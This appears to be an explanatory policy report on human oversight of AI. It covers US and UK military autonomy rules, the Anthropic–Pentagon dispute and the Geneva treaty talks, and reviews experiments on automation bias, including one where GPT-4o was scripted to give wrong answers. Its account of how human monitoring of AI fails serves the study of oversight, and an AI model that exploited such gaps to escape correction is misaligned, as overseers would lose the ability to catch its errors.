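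Lyu and colleagues report a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for oversight are not the ones with the authority or ability to act. Flemisch and colleagues warned against this kind of inconsistency.

The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Lyu and colleagues found participants through professional networks and referrals, and people who work on responsible AI may be especially alert to its failures. Councils could measure the problems themselves, but participants said that people rarely discussed error rates, complaints or near misses when considering whether a tool was working. Without those figures, a council would struggle to prove to a regulator that its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

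## What must the human do under the rules for military AI?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and M-25-21 exempts national security systems, so armed forces mostly write their own rules on human oversight. The main rule for American weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is less strict than the Pentagon's public assurance that a human is always in the loop.

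### Three classes of weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. If operators can stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

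Suppose an operator sees eight enemy tanks on a road and sends an armed drone to destroy them. The drone is semi-autonomous on that mission, even if its software decides the order and timing of the attacks, because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group. If the operator instead tells the drone to patrol the district and attack any tank of that model, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, because a model of tank is only a type of target and the software has to select each tank it attacks.

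In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify objects, bring them to the operator's attention and rank the ones selected, provided the operator decides which to engage. An operator who accepted every suggestion within two seconds would still formally have selected the targets. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows them the system's status, so that they can make informed decisions. It sets no minimum time for those decisions, and neither does the ICO's draft guidance for civilian reviewers.

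The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion could cover much of what the armed forces call human-machine teaming. Planning software that ranks targets for a headquarters may influence hundreds of strikes, but it does not need the directive's review if it is not part of a weapon system. The department's general AI principles would still apply. They make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment and require designers to include a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

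### The senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters operational use, unless it falls into one of four exempt categories. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

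The first review covers design and plans. The officials check that the weapon will allow human judgment, that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. By the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

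An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This partly addresses the problem that software can change overnight while its operators' habits stay the same. But someone still has to decide whether an update is large enough to require a review, and a series of small updates might never trigger one.

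The table applies the rules to some simplified examples.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a ship that an officer has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship while sailors watch | Operator-supervised | No, because it defends a crewed vessel against objects |
| Similar gun that fires at people approaching a base | Operator-supervised | Yes, because its targets are people |
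| Drone that searches a district for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Device that jams enemy drones by itself | Autonomous | Probably not, if it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |

The remaining exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against objects. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and be tested, and officials must document why the weapons don't need senior review.

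The exemption for local defence covers sudden attacks and attacks with many missiles at once, when an operator has the least time for each decision. The reasons for the exemption are that these weapons protect people, fire at objects, and work in a limited area that their crews know well. But those objects can include friendly aircraft, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which happened during air defence.

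The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the policy on human judgment, so a weapon fielded without the review must still, at least on paper, meet that policy's standard.

Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision had turned a vague process into a usable procedure without adding any major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that outsiders could not tell whether anyone used it. The group quoted a 2019 assessment that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official declined to discuss individual systems. The lack of known reviews could mean that the services had built nothing that needed one, that they had relied on the exemptions, or that the reviews were secret.

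### Judgment without approval of each strike

The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, which did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. The 2023 version takes the same approach. It includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, which would be unnecessary if a person had to approve every target.

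The human judgment can come before the moment of firing. Senior officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise it in "planning and employment", which includes deciding whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. The commander in the earlier example, who sends a drone into empty desert for two hours, has made those decisions, even if nobody sees the individual vehicles before the drone fires. If the drone cannot finish the attack within the limits the commander intended, it must break off the attack or request further input from an operator.

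How much judgment is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the department has never clearly defined what counts as appropriate. This flexibility makes violations hard to prove, as it does with meaningful human control. If two officers disagree about whether a commander knew enough about the desert, there is no standard in the directive for settling the disagreement.

The standard also mainly governs how weapons are designed. A weapon can allow a commander to exercise judgment without ensuring that the commander does. The directive therefore separately requires people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators have the necessary training. Campaigners for meaningful human control want a stronger guarantee that a person understands and shapes each attack.

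The 2023 text may not last much longer. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum issued that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline fell in early September, but the department does not appear to have announced a new version since. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) argues that the existing definitions need only an update, although people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

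### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive covers how the department develops and approves weapons, while joint targeting doctrine describes how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

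A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It also discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It says the speed of war and rival countries' progress may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than the present. But the official did not define "critical", so the assurance may not cover decisions that someone classes as routine. The claim about AI may also leave out older automatic weapons such as Phalanx, which follow fixed rules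 that many people would not call AI.

Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop would change the work considerably. A planner who initiates a strike decides that it should happen, while a monitor has to notice any strike that should not happen, among many that should, and act in time. The directive already permits weapons of this kind, so the doctrine matters mainly because it suggests the Pentagon might make the arrangement common.

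The document also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It states that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. The edition has new material on reducing harm to civilians, and it appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

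The Pentagon has not released the document, so outsiders cannot check how the warnings and the new chapter fit together. Earlier editions became public, sometimes after freedom of information requests, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

### Congress and the new command

A department can rewrite its own directive, and this one allows waivers. Congress could set a firmer limit. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed one in its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, completed on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. They largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

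The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specify more of what it requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safes for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate data and record the data and logic behind target selection. An investigator could then reconstruct why a weapon selected a target, which the commander may not know even after the strike.

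The requirement for supervision could be harder to apply. If the law required continuous supervision, commanders could not use a long-range drone wherever jamming might cut its radio link. They might be able to use it there if the law required only the technical means of supervision.

The committee would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure the systems worked as intended against an adaptive enemy. The same year's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make the job much harder.

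The draft would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on a target list produced by software, much as an official can sign a benefit decision after software has selected the claim.

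The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorsed its embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The provisions in the committee's draft would take effect only if they remained in the final act passed by both chambers and signed by the president.

The draft also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon is already building one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

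A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if legislation does not come, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has. The command's mission statement covers building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly, and does not mention human judgment. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command, as it does to every part of the department. But the directive assigns the main duties for design, testing and operator training to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command uses authorities like those of a military service to develop weapons, the department will need to decide which of those duties the command takes on.

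### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how the military uses its AI. The Pentagon began using Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, in 2024, and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. They then fell out over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

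Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Anthropic also wanted people to make the final decision to use force. This is stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which an approved autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person making that decision.

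The Pentagon objected to a supplier having that power. In November 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms stopped the military from using its software for battlefield management or weapons development. The restrictions he described, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), are broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. As under secretary, Michael is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development.

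The Pentagon and Anthropic may disagree less about how the technology is used than about who controls it. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it could change that intention without anyone's consent, whereas a contract term would give Anthropic a say. The Pentagon replies that an elected government should decide which lawful operations to carry out. It also does not want to discover during an operation that a supplier has made its software refuse.

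After the talks collapsed, the government acted against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March 2026. It designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Governments have usually reserved the supply chain risk label for firms connected to foreign adversaries.

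The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government, finding that it had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

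ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might use such restrictions to stop Claude from doing national security work that the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended on what the company did rather than why. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government.

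Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

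The appeals court decided what the Pentagon may do about a supplier it considers unreliable, but none of these rulings settles how much human control a weapon needs. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a company that insists on a person making the final decision risks losing its defence business, and human control over weapons will depend more on the Pentagon's own rules.

### How ten projects followed the Pentagon's guidelines

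The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI guidelines on 14 October 2026. It surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 AI projects in the department. The projects included weapons and tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, gives the main results.

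- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first result is not necessarily bad, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The third is more worrying, because people cannot correct or stop a failing system if nobody is watching for failures, and an official who helps build it should know whether anyone will be. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The survey was also small and relied on what officials reported, so it cannot show how common these problems are across 300 projects.

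The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that a memo is not a department instruction. A weapon that needs senior review under Directive 3000.09 must have a monitoring regime before the forces use it, but a tool that only processes surveillance may have no rules firmer than the tenets, even though it determines what a commander sees.

The office that teaches staff about responsible AI had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly. The Pentagon agreed, but had not made the changes by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

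### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rule is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, so it includes decision-support tools that fall outside Directive 3000.09. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Senior officers in the ministry's main organisations are responsible for ensuring this happens.

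JSP 936 implements a 2022 policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance, as Boardman and McNeish describe. The British standard therefore does not require a person to approve each strike either.

The United States openly provides for autonomous weapons and reviews them, while Britain says it will not have fully autonomous ones. Yet both could accept the commander's two-hour drone mission in the desert, the United States by treating the drone as an autonomous weapon under appropriate human judgment, and Britain by treating it as a weapon with human involvement suited to the context. The two countries' rules differ more in what they cover. A British planning tool that ranks targets has to go through an ethical risk assessment, while a similar American tool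 might fall outside the weapons directive altogether.

### The Geneva talks

National rules bind only the forces of the country that writes them. Human Rights Watch criticised Directive 3000.09 on these grounds, saying it did nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons to other countries. The main forum for an international rule is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

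In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's work was meant to inform the convention's review conference in November 2026. Under its drafts, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war, and would restrict the others, for example by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation. The drafts also combined the rival terms, calling for both human judgement and human control to a degree that suited the context.

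Many states, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, have called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue that states should agree on limits before the weapons become widespread, and that a machine should not decide to kill a person. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called such weapons "morally repugnant", set 2026 as the target for concluding a treaty.

The United States, Russia and India have opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. American officials have argued that the laws of war already apply to every weapon and that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and does not want new rules to hold back useful technology. India has called a treaty premature and worried that it would widen the technological gap between countries.

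A binding treaty might not require a person to approve each strike. Under the two-part approach, a state could keep its automatic missile defences and perhaps some drones that choose among military vehicles in a limited area. But it could no longer decide alone how much human judgment is appropriate, because other states could hold it to the common rule.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one opponent can block a treaty in Geneva. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and India stayed out of both treaties.

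## Do people notice and correct the machine's errors?

Civilian and military rules both depend on people being able to tell when the machine is wrong. Experiments and one unusual set of government records suggest that people sometimes can. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania compensated for many faulty risk scores, while laboratory volunteers adopted an AI assistant's wrong answers about four times in five.

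### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automated industrial processes because they considered human operators unreliable. Yet they left the operators to watch the automation and take over when it failed, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Monitoring a machine is hard when little happens. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display that hardly changes. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Benefits officials who have to record a reason for each decision could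 likewise do so without paying attention to the case.

Taking over from the machine is hard because skills fade without practice. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training. She also pointed out that if a computer is used because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the operator cannot check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

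If benefits software proposes a wrong reduction in one claim out of 50, an official who reviews 20 claims a day will see an error about every two and a half days. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 500, the official will see one about every 25 working days, and could approve everything and still be right 99.8 percent of the time. Claimants are better off overall, but the official has less practice at catching errors and less reason to look for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

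### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as when an official cuts a correct award because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as when an official approves a claim with a large overpayment because the software did not flag it.

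People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

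An agency cannot judge its staff by how often they override the software, because frequent overrides could come from careful checking or from unjustified distrust. To tell the two apart, the agency has to know which recommendations were wrong.

### Child-welfare screeners with the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this question with real decisions, a rare opportunity created by a software fault. Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether an allegation of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that displayed a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child was to be the subject of another call or to be taken into care. If the predicted risk of being taken into care was high enough, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close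 the case without an investigation.

The tool sometimes misread its data, often recording a zero where a family had a history, so staff saw wrong scores on some calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff did use the tool. They still sent about 45 percent of referrals for investigation, but they chose different ones. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the referrals that the model would have placed in its highest-risk category. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent.

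They also compensated when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicion was usually justified. After social workers visited, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but for only 15 percent of the others in that range.

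Staff found false alarms harder to resist. When the tool wrongly placed a referral in the category where closing it required a supervisor's approval, staff investigated 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the category as a whole. Among referrals scored below that category, they were about as likely to investigate one with an inflated score as one with a correct score. The caller may have given good reason for some of the investigations in the 57 percent. The recalculated score is also only the model's prediction and could be wrong about the child.

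The staff may have corrected many of these errors without noticing that the tool was faulty. A screener who listens to the caller and reads the family's records forms a view partly independent of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But they suggest that staff might then have trusted the display and stopped consulting the original records, which would have made them more likely to miss children at risk.

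The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. Bainbridge had the same concern in 1983 about the next generation of operators.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy. They then usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

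People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly, so the experiment included few experts.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of trials with advice, compared with 23 percent for the public. The cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

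Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied on the AI more appropriately than the public did, and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they accept that they cannot prove this. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77 percent correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. Guessing would have produced about 50 percent, and people who are guessing have little basis for rejecting advice, whatever they know about AI.

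In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer, members of the public changed a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. That figure appears to be a percentage of all easier trials with AI advice, including the many in which the advice was right, so the share of wrong advice that people accepted would be higher.

The source of the advice mattered less than its supposed quality. Neither the cadets nor the young members of the public changed their answers significantly more often on the advice of an AI than on the advice of a human analyst. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser.

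### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc made the same comparison in Dutch public administration and published the results in 2023. Participants considered a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. A second study with 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result. Participants could still have relied too heavily on both sources.

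The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence", meaning that people are more likely to accept advice when it matches a stereotype.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence among the civil servants. The third study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade as officials forget the scandal, and the experiment cannot show whether officials in another country would also have avoided selective adherence.

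De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in Kentucky bail decisions, where judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk score when the defendant was black. Overrides can therefore introduce discrimination as well as prevent it.

In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would stop a discriminatory AI system. The 1,400 participants, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either that system or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though participants' own prejudices still affected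 them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The overseers may have had little to notice in any single case. Suppose a system recommends rejecting 60 percent of women and 50 percent of equally qualified men. Any one rejection might look reasonable, because half of the men receive the same recommendation. The discrimination is visible only when someone compares many decisions. Reviewers who approve one file at a time never make that comparison, so asking them to look harder at each file would not solve the problem.

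### A wrong AI assistant and a time limit

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School studied people using a chatbot. They gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, many people immediately think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

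Participants could choose to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o while solving puzzles. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

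The 79.8 percent overstates the assistant's influence, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Participants with no access to AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. With the assistant available, participants solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. A faulty assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

A second experiment, with 485 participants, tested the effect of a time limit. Some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had no limit. The limit made people less accurate but not noticeably more likely to follow bad advice. Those who consulted a faulty assistant followed it 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it.

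Yet *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece on military targeting, reports that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of following a faulty AI. This figure comes from a separate analysis in which Shaw and Nave combined their three experiments and compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. The estimated odds ratio was 3.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

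Most of that increase came from a fall in successful corrections. Under the time limit, people who consulted a faulty assistant rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6.2 percent of cases, about 12 points fewer than without the limit. The share who rejected its answer but gave another wrong one rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 percent. The share who followed the assistant rose by only about 4 points, so time pressure mainly stopped people from working out the right answer. A missile operator with two seconds might similarly sense that a label is wrong but not have time to find out what the object is.

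In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. Government staff rarely get such quick feedback. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may find out months later, when the claimant wins an appeal, or never, because the claimant gives up.

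None of the experiments took place in a workplace, and Shaw told PsyPost that they were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild" (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

### Why the results differ

The Allegheny screeners had the best evidence for checking the machine, because they could hear the caller and search the county's records without relying on the score. The Wharton participants had only their own reasoning, which the puzzles were designed to mislead. An official who receives a claim's risk score without the pay records is closer to the Wharton participants' position, even with years of experience.

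Expertise in the task is the most helpful kind. The screeners knew how to assess a family and the cadets could recognise an aircraft, so both had some basis for disagreeing with the advice. General knowledge of AI protects less, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little of it can make people overconfident. In the Wharton experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to resist them. An awareness course that mainly persuades staff that AI is useful could therefore make their oversight worse.

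People need time to use the evidence they have. The participants identifying aircraft had seconds, while the screeners had time to inspect the underlying data, which De-Arteaga and colleagues list among the conditions that probably helped them. A county that doubled each screener's calls might lose much of this protection, even if it kept the same software and formal rules.

A reviewer's prior beliefs can help or harm the person affected. The Wharton assistant's wrong answers were ones people already found tempting, and the Dutch participants were more willing to accept a prediction that matched a stereotype. An error that contradicts what the reviewer expects is easier to catch. In a benefits office where staff already believe that self-employed claimants hide income, a false alarm about a self-employed claimant may be especially likely to go uncorrected.

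The type of question matters too. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias has used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts of human behaviour, where even the best prediction is often wrong. Governments use software for both kinds of task. An official can check a claimant's declared income against a payslip but has no way to look up whether a child will come to harm next year. A reviewer who disagrees with a forecast may therefore never find out who was right.

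Researchers have done little to test these findings with current AI models. Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with stronger models. The West Point study is recent, but its AI advice was scripted, as in the original survey. The Allegheny tool was a statistical model from 2016. No published study appears to have repeated the Allegheny or Dutch research with a current language model.

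Experiments with scripted advice can still show how people respond to a wrong recommendation, but the scripted errors may not resemble those that current models make. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs instead of obvious failures. A screener can spot a zero in place of a family's history because it contradicts the county's own records. But when a well-written case summary omits an important sentence, the reader has nothing to check it against without opening the original file. If newer models also make fewer errors, reviewers will have less practice at finding them. Both changes could make oversight harder, but experiments have not yet established by how much.

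### Does mandatory oversight protect flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials have discretion to override the machine, and others asked for meaningful human input. Green argued that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that earlier research suggests they usually cannot.

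Green also argues that these policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm's accuracy or fairness by promising that an official will review its output. If the official cannot catch the errors, the public has accepted a faulty system because of a safeguard that does not work. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". The agency and the supplier can then blame the official when something goes wrong.

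The evidence only partly supports the claim that people cannot notice and correct the machine's errors. The Joint Research Centre's results support it most directly, because the overseers were professionals and their review did not prevent discrimination. The Wharton results also support it, at least for people with no independent evidence. The Allegheny records show that overseers do not always fail, since experienced staff compensated for many scores that were too low. But the same staff still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly placed in its top category. They were much better at finding a child the tool had missed than at sparing a family it had wrongly flagged, so an agency that cites the Allegheny records as proof that oversight works should say which kind of error it means.

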